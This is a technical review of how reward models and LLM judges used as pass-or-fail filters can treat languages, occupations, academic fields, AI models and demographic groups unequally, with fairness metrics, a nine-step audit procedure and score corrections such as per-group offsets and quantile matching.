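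The biases in the table also affect a judge's ratings as a whole, whereas the language problem is a difference between groups of inputs. Moving the cut-off can reduce an overall bias, but not one that differs between occupations.

The data on occupations are too noisy to show how common such differences are. Workers accept most of the sampled responses in 68.7% of occupations, so labelling every occupation acceptable would be wrong for 31.3% of them. GPT-OSS-120B does barely better, disagreeing with the workers' majority in 30.9%. But the workers' averages are unreliable. When Lyu and Thompson split the workers in each occupation into two random halves, the halves' averages had a median correlation of only 0.049, so much of the apparent disagreement about particular occupations may be noise.

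### Other judges with a pass mark

Most of the judges in the workplace study were too strict, but judges of other tasks can be too lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges wrongly accepted failed attempts three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. These ratios also depend on how many attempts in the test had failed, and a count of wrong verdicts does not show how well the judges would have ranked the attempts.

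An LLM judge can also get the average score about right. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to mark German law exams from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. On 45 solutions that people had also marked, the main judge's average was within 0.01 points of the human average. The judge had a model solution and a rubric with ten separately scored criteria, which may have helped. Its individual marks still differed from the human average by a mean of 10.8 points.

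Five other judges differed in strictness but ranked the 12 AI systems in the study in almost the same order as the main judge, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. Changing the judge would therefore have little effect on the leaderboard, but could considerably change the number of passes. In the main judge's results for published exam cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 51.5 points and passes 50% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averages only 7 points less and passes 26%.

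### Responses from particular AI models

In the workplace study, the AI model that wrote the response accounted for 34.6% of the variance in the listwise Qwen judge's ratings, compared with 5.8% in the workers' ratings. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a related bias in reward models, which score some AI models' responses higher than human preferences justify.

Researchers used five reward models to score many AI models' responses to the same 805 questions. They then compared each AI model's average score with its Chatbot Arena Elo rating, which is based on users' votes. The scores generally rose with the ratings, but some models were clear exceptions. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference data, sometimes scored higher than models with much better ratings. The other overrated models had also been trained on preferences, so they may have learned to produce features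 that reward models score more highly than people do.

The Elo ratings of an overrated model O and a reference model R imply how often O should win:

P(O wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. The reward model's predicted win rate for O over R is the average of sigmoid(s_O − s_R) over all prompts, where s_O and s_R are the scores of the two models' responses. Zhu and colleagues add a constant Δ to every score for O, choosing the value that makes the predicted win rate match the one implied by the ratings.

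For example, suppose the ratings imply that O should win 40% of the time, but O's response leads by 1.39 on every prompt, which gives a predicted win rate of 80%. Setting Δ to −1.79 changes the lead to −0.40 and the predicted win rate to 40%. The researchers then use the corrected scores to label the better response in each pair, and fine-tune the reward model on those pairs.

They estimated the correction from Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini responses to 20,000 prompts. As a control, they also fine-tuned each reward model on the same responses without correcting the scores. The table shows accuracy on the chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs. The mismatch is the error in the predicted win rate as a share of the largest possible error.

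| Reward model | Mismatch before correction | Original accuracy | Accuracy after uncorrected training | Accuracy after corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 68.7% | 68.9% | 73.9% |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 60.8% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| GRM | 0.508 | 63.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 60.0% | 58.5% | 60.2% |

The correction helped most for Skywork, which had the largest mismatch, while BTRM, which had the smallest, scored about the same as before. The gains were smaller outside chat. Corrected training beat uncorrected training by at most 1.5 points on average across all of RM-Bench, and the correction made no difference for Mistral.

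Pairwise accuracy can detect this bias when the two responses in a pair come from different AI models, but not when they come from the same model, because the same offset then applies to both scores and cancels. A fixed cut-off applied to data from many AI models would still favour the overrated ones, but Zhu and colleagues measured average scores and win rates rather than acceptance rates, so they did not test this directly.

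The correction also relies on Elo ratings to measure quality. A rating combines votes on many kinds of prompts, so a model could be better on the prompts used for the correction than its overall rating would indicate. Lowering all its scores by the same amount would then penalise good responses. Elo ratings only compare models with each other, so matching scores to them does not show which responses are acceptable.

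### Academic fields

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour some academic fields in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They collected 2,000 papers in each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. For each paper, the prompt asked for an abstract matching the title, and the response was the real abstract. They assumed that experts write equally good abstracts in every field, so a fair reward model should give every field the same average score.

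All eight reward models' scores differed between fields by a statistically significant amount, and for each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly. With 2,000 papers per field, even small differences would be significant, so their size matters more. The published test statistics imply that the field explains between 3.0% and 18.5% of the variance in a model's scores, which is similar to the effect of language in the 23-language study.

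Song and colleagues did not apply a threshold, but the same statistics allow a rough estimate of its effect. If the scores and the fields' averages both follow bell curves, the highest- and lowest-scoring fields would be about 0.5 standard deviations apart for the most even model and 1.4 for the least even. A threshold halfway between them would produce acceptance-rate gaps of about 21 and 53 percentage points, by the earlier formula.

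Some of this difference may reflect real differences in the quality of the abstracts. Conventions vary between fields, so economics abstracts may be clearer than mathematics abstracts, or the reverse. For five of the seven models compared with Nemotron-4-340B, average scores by field correlated above 0.8 with Nemotron's. Either a shared bias or a real difference in the texts would produce this agreement. Human ratings of the abstracts would help distinguish between the two explanations.

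Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer, because the top two models on RewardBench have the smallest gaps between fields. But they measure each gap as a percentage of the model's average score, and that average has no fixed meaning for a model trained on comparisons. Adding 100 to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any preference, and an average close to zero inflates it. One model's gap is 263%, and another's is −112% because its average is negative.

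Nemotron-4-340B ranks first on RewardBench and has a gap of only 12%. But its test statistic, which does not depend on the average score, shows the second-largest differences between fields relative to the spread within each field. The study therefore provides little evidence that a high benchmark rank protects against offsets. It also does not report pairwise accuracy for individual fields.

### Race and gender in images

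Image reward models score how good an image is, usually in relation to a text prompt. Developers use them to filter training images, choose among generated ones and improve image generators. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores depend on the race and gender of the person shown. The study used sets of images designed to differ only in those attributes, although some also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair or background. The images in each set therefore have nearly the same content, but they match less closely than a text and its translation.

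Two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative descriptions such as "dishonest". This suggests a general bonus for images of White people. VQAScore, by contrast, ranked White people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones, which a fixed offset for each racial group could not produce.

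The effect of gender also depended on the prompt. The models tended to score an image higher when the gender of the person shown matched that of most workers in the occupation named in the prompt. A correction that adds one constant for each gender would therefore miss much of the bias.

Race and gender are properties of the image, so a reward model can end up comparing images of different groups for the same prompt. The offset then affects selection and training, as it does when a language model can answer the same prompt in different languages. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with prompts that did not mention race, repeatedly adjusting an image generator's random starting point to raise the reward. Of the images that originally showed non-White people, a classifier labelled 89.2% as showing White people after optimisation with HPS, and 76.1% after optimisation with ImageReward.

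The classifier could make mistakes, particularly because it is based on CLIP, one of the reward models being tested. Still, the language study included no comparable experiment. Abdel Magid and colleagues report rankings and standardised score differences but do not apply a cut-off to the rewards, so the image experiment does not show how many images of each group would pass a filter. They also do not report how accurately the models order images within each group.

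### Arithmetic answers

In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) tested Jev, an evaluator that returns a decision with a probability instead of written text. Jev ordered answers very well but accepted too many wrong ones. Each question was a simple calculation with three candidate answers, and sometimes all three were wrong. For example, 674 + 27 − 60 is 641, but the candidates were 642, 639 and 644.

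Jev checked each candidate separately and accepted it if the probability that it was correct was at least 0.5. The researchers asked identical questions with two output formats for the verdict: a choice between the options "true" and "false", and a built-in true-or-false type called Boolean.

With the choice format, Jev gave a randomly selected correct answer a higher probability than a randomly selected wrong one 98.5% of the time. But it accepted more than one candidate in 55 of 200 sets of three, although no set had more than one correct answer. With the Boolean format, this happened in only 3 of 200 sets. When all three candidates were wrong, Jev rejected all of them in 27% of sets with the choice format and 99% with the Boolean format.

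The cut-off was a large part of the problem. With the cut-off raised to 0.74, a value chosen on separate questions, Jev correctly rejected everything on 90% of menus, up from 27%. When one answer was correct, Jev made no mistakes on 86% of menus, up from 61%.

The failure on the arithmetic test differs from an offset between languages or topics. The 98.5% figure comes from comparing answers to different questions as well as answers to the same question, so a large offset between questions would have lowered it. Jev's probabilities for wrong answers were often too high throughout the test, so a single higher cut-off fixed most of the errors.

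The best cut-off may still vary by type of question. Zhong and colleagues chose 0.80 for purchase totals and 0.66 for time calculations, but they based each value on only 20 problems, so the difference could be due to chance. Jev is not a reward model trained on preferences, so these results do not show that preference training causes the same problem.

### Which studies show the whole pattern?

The table compares these studies with the 23-language study.

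| Study | Was content equal across groups? | Acceptance at a cut-off? | Pairwise accuracy reported alongside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, languages | Approximately, through translation | Yes | Yes for chat and safety, but not for the category with the largest gap |
| Lyu and Thompson, workplace tasks | Yes between judges, but not between occupations | Yes | Yes, but at most 0.658 |
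| Zhu and colleagues, AI models | No, but Elo ratings provide a measure of quality | No, average scores and win rates | Yes, overall but not for each AI model |
| Song and colleagues, academic fields | No, equal quality is an assumption | No, average scores | No, only benchmark ranks |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues, race and gender | Nearly | No, rankings and score differences | No |
| Zhong and colleagues, arithmetic | Yes, between output formats | Yes | Not within menus, but 98.5% across all candidates in the choice format |

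Only the language study shows all three parts of the failure in reward models, and its clearest example is the English and Ukrainian safety scores from Skywork-LLaMA. The arithmetic study comes closest outside language, but it tests a different kind of evaluator and compares two of that evaluator's output formats. The studies of AI models, academic fields and images show that reward-model scores can shift between groups other than languages, but not how many acceptable responses or images a filter would wrongly block in each group.

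## Which measurements reveal the failure, and what counts as one?

A gap in acceptance rates is an error if the groups contain equally good responses. With parallel data they do, apart from translation flaws, so the rates should match. In ordinary traffic, one group may have better responses, so a developer needs human labels to tell whether a gap is an error. Several metrics that developers use to check calibration or fairness cannot detect an offset.

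### Three standards of equal treatment

Call a response good if human raters would accept it and bad if they would not. A group's base rate is the share of its responses that are good. Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions mainly use three standards to compare groups:

- Equal acceptance: the filter passes the same share of responses in every group.
- Equal error rates: the filter blocks the same share of good responses, and passes the same share of bad ones, in every group.
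- Calibration within groups: of the responses that get a 70% chance of being good, 70% are good in every group, and likewise for every other percentage.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, call these independence, separation and sufficiency. The three criteria generally conflict when base rates differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a conflict between calibration within groups and a version of equal error rates that uses no threshold. This version requires the average score of good items to be the same in every group, and likewise for bad items. It can hold together with calibration only if the groups have equal base rates or the evaluator predicts every case perfectly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows a similar conflict for yes-or-no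 decisions.

The theorem explains how both claims in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, can be true. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that its risk estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups.

For example, groups A and B have 300 responses each, of which 120 are good in A (a base rate of 40%) and 180 in B (60%). A perfectly calibrated evaluator that gives each response either an 80% or a 20% chance of being good must give the 80% estimate to 100 responses in A and 200 in B to match these base rates.

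The table compares three ways of using these estimates. The first passes every response with an estimate above 50%. The other two equalise acceptance or error rates, which requires randomly passing some of A's responses estimated at 20% and randomly blocking some of B's estimated at 80%.

| Rule | Responses passed | Good responses among those passed | Good responses blocked | Bad responses passed |
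|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | A 33%, B 67% | A 80%, B 80% | A 33%, B 11% | A 11%, B 33% |
| Equal acceptance | A 50%, B 50% | A 60%, B 80% | A 25%, B 33% | A 33%, B 25% |
| Equal error rates | A 45%, B 55% | A 64%, B 80% | A 27%, B 27% | A 27%, B 27% |

With a single threshold, acceptance rates differ by 33 points even though the evaluator has no offset. Forcing the rates to be equal would lower the share of accepted responses in A that are good from 80% to 60%.

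Benger and Ligett use an identity that shows why something has to differ:

base rate = (share passed × share of passed responses that are good) + (share blocked × share of blocked responses that are good)

For group A with one threshold, the calculation gives a base rate of 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4. If A and B had the same acceptance rate and the same shares of good responses among accepted and rejected responses, their base rates would also be the same.

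Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one standard over the others. For a quality filter, calibration within groups is the most direct check that a score means the same thing in every group. Error rates are still worth reporting because they show which group's good responses the filter blocks most often.

Parallel data removes the conflict because the base rates are equal. An evaluator that gave every version of a response the same score would have the same acceptance and error rates for every group at any threshold, and one calibration curve would fit them all. But translation can change a response's quality. If it turned 5% of the responses from bad to good, even a perfect filter would have a 5-point gap in acceptance rates. A developer should have bilingual raters estimate how often this happens before treating a small gap as an error.

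### Acceptance rates over a range of thresholds

The simplest test is to plot each group's acceptance rate against the threshold. An offset moves a group's whole curve sideways, while a difference in spread makes the curves cross. This test measures the filter's behaviour directly and needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

Results at a single cut-off can be misleading. Lyu and Thompson checked how often LLM judges disagreed with workers about whether most responses in an occupation were acceptable. Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed on 69.4% of occupations at a cut-off of 5, 88.3% at 6, 68.4% at 7 and 48.2% at 8. Disagreement was greatest where a small change in the cut-off reclassified the most responses.

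Group acceptance rates cannot reveal offsets that cancel within a group. If scores are too high on medical questions and too low on coding questions in every language, the languages can have identical curves while the filter makes many mistakes in each. The developer has to repeat the test by topic to find these offsets.

### Average bias and spread

With parallel data, a developer can subtract each response's English score from its Hindi score and average the differences. This estimates the shift between the languages more precisely than comparing unrelated samples, because differences in quality between responses cancel. Reward-model scores have no fixed unit, so the developer should divide the result by the standard deviation of scores within a language.

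For a judge that uses the same scale as human raters, the equivalent is signed mean bias, which is the judge's average rating minus the human average. The sign shows whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than the raters. The ratio of standard deviations shows whether the judge's ratings are more tightly bunched than the raters'.

These two numbers help explain a gap but cannot rule one out, as the workplace results for GPT-OSS-120B showed. A developer therefore still needs the acceptance rates.

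### Calibration curves by group

Pointwise calibration curves show whether the same score indicates the same quality in each group. The developer asks people to label a sample of responses as good or bad, bins them by score, and calculates the share of good responses in each bin for each group. If the curves differ near the threshold, responses that barely pass the filter are less likely to be good in one group than in another.

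The bins near the threshold matter most for a filter, because small score errors change decisions there. They also need the most labels. With 100 labelled responses in a bin, the share of good responses has a margin of error of up to 10 points. That is precise enough to detect a 40-point difference between languages, but not a 5-point one.

Comparing the overall quality of each group's passed responses can't replace comparing the curves. Benger and Ligett point out that the share of passed responses that are good usually differs between groups when one threshold is applied to perfectly calibrated scores. For example, if the scores correctly give every passed response in one group a 60% chance of being good and every passed response in another a 90% chance, the shares will be about 60% and 90%.

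A good calibration curve does not guarantee a useful evaluator. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of assigning everyone the base rate as their probability, which is perfectly calibrated if all groups have the same base rate. A reward model that did this would give good and bad responses the same score, so developers have to check ordering as well as calibration.

### Cross-group pairs

An offset no longer cancels when the pairwise test compares a good response from one group with a bad response from another, as in the earlier example of translating one response in a pair.

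Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, developed a measure of this kind. The usual AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Their cross-group version, xAUC, takes the two items from different groups:

xAUC(A, B) = P(score of a good item in A > score of a bad item in B)

The developer estimates how often a good item in group A outscores a bad item in group B by comparing every such pair. The developer must also compare good items in B with bad items in A, because an offset between the groups that hurts good items in one helps good items in the other.

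In this example, the scores of good and bad responses in groups A and B each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Within each group, good responses score 6 points higher than bad ones on average, and an offset adds 5 points to every score in group B. The difference between two independently chosen scores has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.07. The 6-point gap within each group is therefore 0.85 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 80.2%. The table shows all four comparisons.

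| | Bad response from A | Bad response from B |
|---|---|---|
| Good response from A | 80.2% | 55.6% |
| Good response from B | 94.0% | 80.2% |

A good response in A scores only 1 point higher than a bad response in B on average, so the evaluator gets the order wrong 44.4% of the time, compared with 19.8% within a group. A good response in B scores 11 points higher than a bad response in A on average, and the error is 6.0%. Combining all four comparisons gives an AUC of 77.5%, only 2.7 percentage points below the within-group AUC of 80.2%, so a developer who calculated only the combined AUC could easily miss the problem.

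The two average leads also give the size of the offset. Write g for the average score of good responses in a group and b for the average score of bad ones. The difference between the leads is:

(g_B − b_A) − (g_A − b_B) = (g_B + b_B) − (g_A + b_A)

In the offset example, the two cross-language leads differ by 11 − 1 = 10, twice the offset of 5. Compression can leave this difference at zero. In the earlier compression example, the good and bad answers score +3 and −3 in English but +1.5 and −1.5 in Hindi, so both cross-language leads are 4.5. Yet a cut-off of −2 would block the bad English answer and pass the bad Hindi one. Comparing the acceptance rates for bad responses in each language would reveal this problem.

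Kallus and Zhou tested the measure on a risk model they trained on the COMPAS data, in which a higher score meant a lower predicted risk of reoffending. Within-group AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so the model seemed slightly better for Black defendants. But it ranked Black defendants who had not reoffended above white defendants who had reoffended violently in only 60.4% of comparisons. With the races reversed, the figure was 81.3%. COMPAS's developer had cited similar within-group AUCs as evidence that the original tool was fair.

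Unequal base rates alone can also make the two directions differ, without any offset. Kallus and Zhou report that their model was well calibrated within each group. In the earlier example with base rates of 40% and 60%, the evaluator is perfectly calibrated and its AUC is 77.8% within each group, counting ties as half, but the cross-group figures are 66.7% for good responses in A and 88.9% for good responses in B. Parallel data has equal base rates, which rules out this explanation.

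A developer can run the test across languages on M-RewardBench by comparing the English chosen response with the Hindi rejected response to the same prompt, then swapping the languages. Using the same prompt makes the test more precise than comparing unrelated responses, because differences in prompt difficulty cancel out.

### Metrics that share the blind spot

Some metrics use only score differences within a prompt, so they can't detect an offset even though they sound as if they would. The most common is expected calibration error on pairs. *RewardUQ*, a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, also gives each score an upper and lower bound and checks whether the two responses' ranges overlap. An offset moves both ranges by the same amount, so this check can't detect it either.

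Thies and colleagues define several kinds of calibration for models that predict how people would rank a list of items. The strictest requires correct probabilities for all possible rankings, which also guarantees correct probabilities for pairs and for the top of the list. A reward model can meet even this standard and still have a large offset between languages, because an offset added to every score in a list cancels in the Plackett-Luce model.

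Their test on RewardBench 2, in which a reward model scores four responses to each prompt, also measures calibration only within prompts. They left out the Ties category, in which several answers can be correct. The models' calibration ranking agreed most closely with their rankings on the overall leaderboard, on safety, and on staying on topic.

The paper's appendix defines each probability as a response's raw score divided by the sum of all four scores. Under that formula, adding the same number to every score would change the probabilities. Scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1 would give the first response a 50% chance of being best, but adding 6 to each would lower it to 30%. Negative scores, which are common in reward models, could even produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. The standard formula applies the exponential function to each score first and gives 71% in both cases. Thies and colleagues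 probably used the standard formula, since they describe the result as a Plackett-Luce probability and mention the exponential step elsewhere.

Fairness metrics can have the same limitation. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models to treat demographic groups equally. Its main measure is the average probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred, which should be similar in every group. On a census task of predicting employment, training with this constraint reduced the largest difference between groups from 0.037 to 0.007.

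Choi and colleagues also define versions of equalised odds and counterfactual fairness, but both use the same preference probability, so an offset to one group's scores changes none of the three measures. The measures are still relevant to RLHF, where the offset usually cancels, and Choi and colleagues prove that fairness as they define it carries over from the reward model to the language model. But a filter using a reward model that meets all three criteria could still pass very different shares of equally good responses from different groups.

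Pairwise calibration error is also hard to compare between models or groups that differ in accuracy. Suppose two evaluators are always 95% confident. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 75%, their calibration errors are 5 and 20 points, although they express the same confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this effect in language models' confidence in their own answers. Across 40 comparisons, the greater a model's advantage in accuracy, the lower its calibration error tended to be relative to the other model's (correlation −0.67). After they controlled for accuracy, the model that had seemed better calibrated often turned out to be worse calibrated.

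The arithmetic also applies to preference probabilities, although Yang and colleagues did not test reward models. Part of the link that Thies and colleagues found between calibration and accuracy may therefore be automatic. A reward model that orders English pairs more accurately than Hindi pairs can have a lower calibration error in English without being better at estimating its own certainty. As one remedy, Yang and colleagues compare two models only on cases where both are right or both are wrong, which kept a median of 78% of their data.

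### What happens when developers select by accuracy?

Lyu and Thompson tested how much the choice of metric matters when selecting a judge. They split the 515 workplace tasks in half at random, chose one of 32 judge configurations using the first half and measured its performance on the second. They repeated this 1,000 times. Acceptance error is the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the workers', in percentage points.

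| Selection rule | Average acceptance error | Middle 95% of splits | Average pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pairwise accuracy | 10.5 points | 7.7 to 24.1 | 0.657 |
| Lowest acceptance error | 5.8 points | 3.6 to 8.3 | 0.639 |
| Smallest average bias | 17.3 points | 14.4 to 19.9 | 0.546 |

Selecting for the right acceptance rate nearly halved the error and lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.018. Selecting for the smallest average bias was the worst choice, because it led to GPT-OSS-120B every time. Pairwise accuracy was also almost useless for finding judges that agreed with workers about which tasks or occupations had better responses. Across the configurations, its correlation with that agreement was −0.06 for tasks and 0.00 for occupations.

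The experiment illustrates the risk but does not show how large the error would be elsewhere. The researchers had already examined these judges on the same tasks, and the judges were not very accurate. The acceptance error is averaged over all tasks, so a judge could have a low error while being too strict in one occupation and too lenient in another.

Acceptance error should not be the only criterion. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, so a filter that passed a random 61.1% would have almost no acceptance error but could not tell good responses from bad. Lyu and Thompson also tried choosing the most accurate judge among those within 5 percentage points of the workers' acceptance rate. No judge qualified in 72% of the splits, so there they chose the one with the lowest acceptance error. When no judge qualifies, a developer may need to correct the scores or find another judge.

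### An audit procedure

The sample has to be large enough to separate a real gap from chance. The earlier noise estimate for the 23-language study put the language-specific variance of a pass-or-fail result at about 0.099 for a median threshold. If two languages have the same n responses in translation, the difference between their acceptance rates has a variance of about 2 × 0.099/n. For a margin of error of 5 points, the developer needs:

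n = 2 × 0.099 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 304

Two unrelated samples would need about 768 responses each, because differences between the responses would add noise. Even with 304 parallel responses, chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages. Strict filters need larger samples. If a safety filter passes 2% of harmful responses, 300 harmful responses would yield only about six passes, too few to compare languages.

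Lyu and Thompson list six things for studies that combine judges' scores to report: the decision, ordering, score levels, simple controls, uncertainty and separate data for confirmation. The procedure below adapts their list to a filter that serves several groups.

1. Write down what the scores will decide, which groups to compare, the range of thresholds and the largest gap that would be tolerable. Do this before looking at the results.
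2. Collect parallel data with a good and a bad response to each prompt. Ask bilingual raters to check that each version is equally good, not just that the better response is still better.
3. Report pairwise accuracy for each group, with half credit for ties, and the share of pairs in which the evaluator gives different scores. Randomise the order of responses if a judge rates several together.
4. Calculate acceptance rates for good and bad responses separately, by group and threshold. At strict thresholds, report the ratio between groups as well as the gap.
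5. Compare average scores and spreads, then test cross-group pairs in both directions. These results help to distinguish an offset from compression.
6. Estimate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, keeping all versions of a prompt together. To find the gap that chance would produce, shuffle the language labels among the versions of each response, recalculate the gap and repeat this about 1,000 times.
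7. Label a sample of real traffic and plot calibration curves by group, with extra labels near the threshold. Get several ratings for some responses to measure how often raters disagree.
8. Compare the evaluator with simple predictors, such as one based on word frequencies or one that gives every response its group's average. If these do as well, the evaluator's agreement with people may reflect little more than superficial patterns.
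9. Repeat the main measurements on new prompts after choosing the evaluator and threshold. The data used to make the choice will usually make the result look better than it is.

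## Can scores be corrected after training?

A developer who finds an offset can correct the scores without retraining the evaluator, but the correction has to differ between groups because applying the same recalibration to all scores cannot close a gap between them. In the 23-language study, subtracting a separate offset for each language removed about two-thirds of the acceptance-rate gap, and the rest is about what chance would produce. A filter with the right acceptance rates can still accept the wrong responses.

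### One recalibration for all groups

Recalibration replaces every score s with g(s), where g is an increasing function. One example is a curve that converts reward scores into the chance that a response is acceptable. Because g is increasing, a response clears the old threshold τ exactly when its new score clears g(τ):

s > τ if and only if g(s) > g(τ)

Suppose a developer sets the threshold τ so that half of all responses pass. After recalibration, the threshold that passes half is g(τ), and the same responses pass. This holds for any target rate. Whatever curve g the developer chose, Skywork-LLaMA would still accept 23% of the rejected safety responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

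Target rates are also used outside language. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set the confidence thresholds of image classifiers to accept about 80% of unaltered development images, then applied the same thresholds to altered versions of images. If an increasing function were applied to all of a classifier's confidence values, its threshold would move with them and every image would get the same decision as before.

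Recalibration does change decisions if the threshold is a fixed number on the new scale, such as a 50% chance of being acceptable. In the earlier example of two groups with mean scores of 0 and 5 and a standard deviation of 5, a raw threshold of 2.5 accepts 30.9% of the first group and 69.1% of the second. If recalibration converts a raw score of 5 to a 50% chance, the acceptance rates become 15.9% and 50.0%. The gap narrows from 38.3 to 34.1 percentage points, but raising the raw threshold to 5 would have done the same.

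### Subtracting an offset for each group

Zhou and colleagues estimate a language's offset as its average score minus the average over all languages, and subtract it from every score in that language:

b̂(ℓ) = mean score in language ℓ − mean score over all languages

s′ = s − b̂(ℓ)

Subtracting the offset b̂(ℓ) from each raw score s is the same as keeping the raw scores and giving each language its own threshold, because the corrected score is above a threshold T when s is above T + b̂(ℓ). In the two-group example, the overall mean is 2.5, so the offsets are −2.5 and 2.5. With T = 2.5, the raw thresholds become 0 and 5, and each group's acceptance rate is 50%. Pairwise accuracy within each language stays the same.

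The table shows the acceptance-rate gap for the reward models at a median threshold.

| Category | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Harder chat | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |
| Average | 33.4 points | 11.6 points |

The average gap falls by 65%. Zhou and colleagues report 60.9%, probably because they average the percentage reductions of the 16 combinations of reward model and category.

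The correction subtracts each language's deviation from the overall mean, which gives every language the same average score and would do so even if the scores were random numbers. It therefore always removes 100% of the variance between the languages' averages, so this result can't confirm, as the paper claims, that a single constant per language captures the differences. The acceptance-rate gap is a better test, because nothing in the calculation forces it to zero.

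The remaining 11.6 points are close to the gap of about 12 points expected from chance alone in the earlier estimate. However, Zhou and colleagues appear to have estimated the offsets from the same responses on which they measured the gap, so subtracting the offsets also removes some of the chance variation. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, this lowers the language-specific variance of a pass-or-fail result from 0.099 to 0.069 and the expected chance gap to about 10 points. If the offsets came from a separate set of 100 responses, their own sampling error would raise the variance to 0.129 and the chance gap to about 14 points.

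The correction removes nearly all of the systematic gap that this test could detect, but the gap will probably be somewhat larger on new responses.

### What an offset leaves behind

Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to unequal spread. After the correction, scores have a standard deviation of 5.92 in English but only 4.70 in Hindi, and this difference matters most at strict thresholds. If the scores follow bell curves centred on 0, a threshold of 10 accepts 4.6% of the English responses and 1.7% of the Hindi ones. A strict filter on the corrected scores would therefore favour English, although the raw scores favoured Hindi.

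The other cause they name is that evaluators score some responses differently depending on the language, even after the correction. This interaction between language and response accounts for 18.8% of the variance in corrected scores on average, ranging from 10.8% for BTRM to 25.3% for Skywork-Gemma. It doesn't necessarily create a gap in acceptance rates, because gains for some responses can offset losses for others. In a sample of 100, the remaining imbalance is the chance variation in the estimate above.

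The interaction matters more for individual responses. By the same estimate, if two languages have equal acceptance rates at a median threshold, about 2 × 0.099, or 20%, of responses pass in one language and fail in the other. Translation flaws may justify some of these differences. Wei and colleagues show with image classifiers that separate totals for original and altered images do not identify which accepted images were later rejected. A developer therefore has to compare the versions of each response to count changed decisions.

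Offsets also vary by category. Zhou and colleagues estimated a separate set for each reward model and category, or 92 offsets per model. For Skywork-Gemma, English has the highest average score of any language on reasoning and the lowest on safety. The English average across all categories is below the model's mean, so using a single English offset would raise English scores in every category and widen the gap on reasoning. A filter that handles mixed requests would have to identify the category as well as the language.

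Offsets can also make the filter worse if they are estimated only from rejected responses. In the earlier compression example, the good and bad answers score +3 and −3 in English but +1.5 and −1.5 in Hindi. A developer who looked only at the bad answers would conclude that Hindi scores are 1.5 points too high and subtract 1.5, leaving the Hindi answers at 0 and −3. With a cut-off of 1, the filter made no mistakes before the correction, but it would now block the good Hindi answer. Developers should therefore estimate offsets from both good and bad responses, and check the acceptance rate of each separately.

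### Matching whole distributions

Quantile matching corrects the spread and shape of the scores as well as their average. It replaces each score with the score at the same percentile of a reference distribution. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use it to convert an LLM judge's ratings to a human scale:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's ratings at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human rating at that percentile. If 40% of the judge's ratings are 3 or lower, a 3 is replaced by the human rating at the 40th percentile.

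To correct differences between languages, a developer could use the pooled scores of all languages as the reference:

s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_ℓ(s))

Here F_ℓ is the distribution of scores in language ℓ. If all the distributions are bell curves, this is the same as shifting and rescaling the scores:

s′ = m_ref + (σ_ref / σ_ℓ) · (s − m_ℓ)

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation. On the data used to fit it, the method gives every language nearly the same acceptance rate at every threshold, not just at the median.

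Matching score distributions across groups assumes that quality has the same distribution in every group. That is reasonable for parallel data, but on ordinary traffic it would force equal acceptance rates on groups whose quality differs. Offsets estimated from traffic averages rely on the weaker assumption that average quality is the same in every group. A developer can avoid the problem by fitting the correction on parallel data and applying it to traffic.

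Rescaling scores, unlike subtracting a constant, changes the preference probabilities within a language. If Hindi scores are compressed because Hindi labellers disagree more often, the raw differences may correctly predict how often they prefer each response, and stretching them would make the predictions overconfident. A developer who also uses those probabilities can keep the raw scores to compute them.

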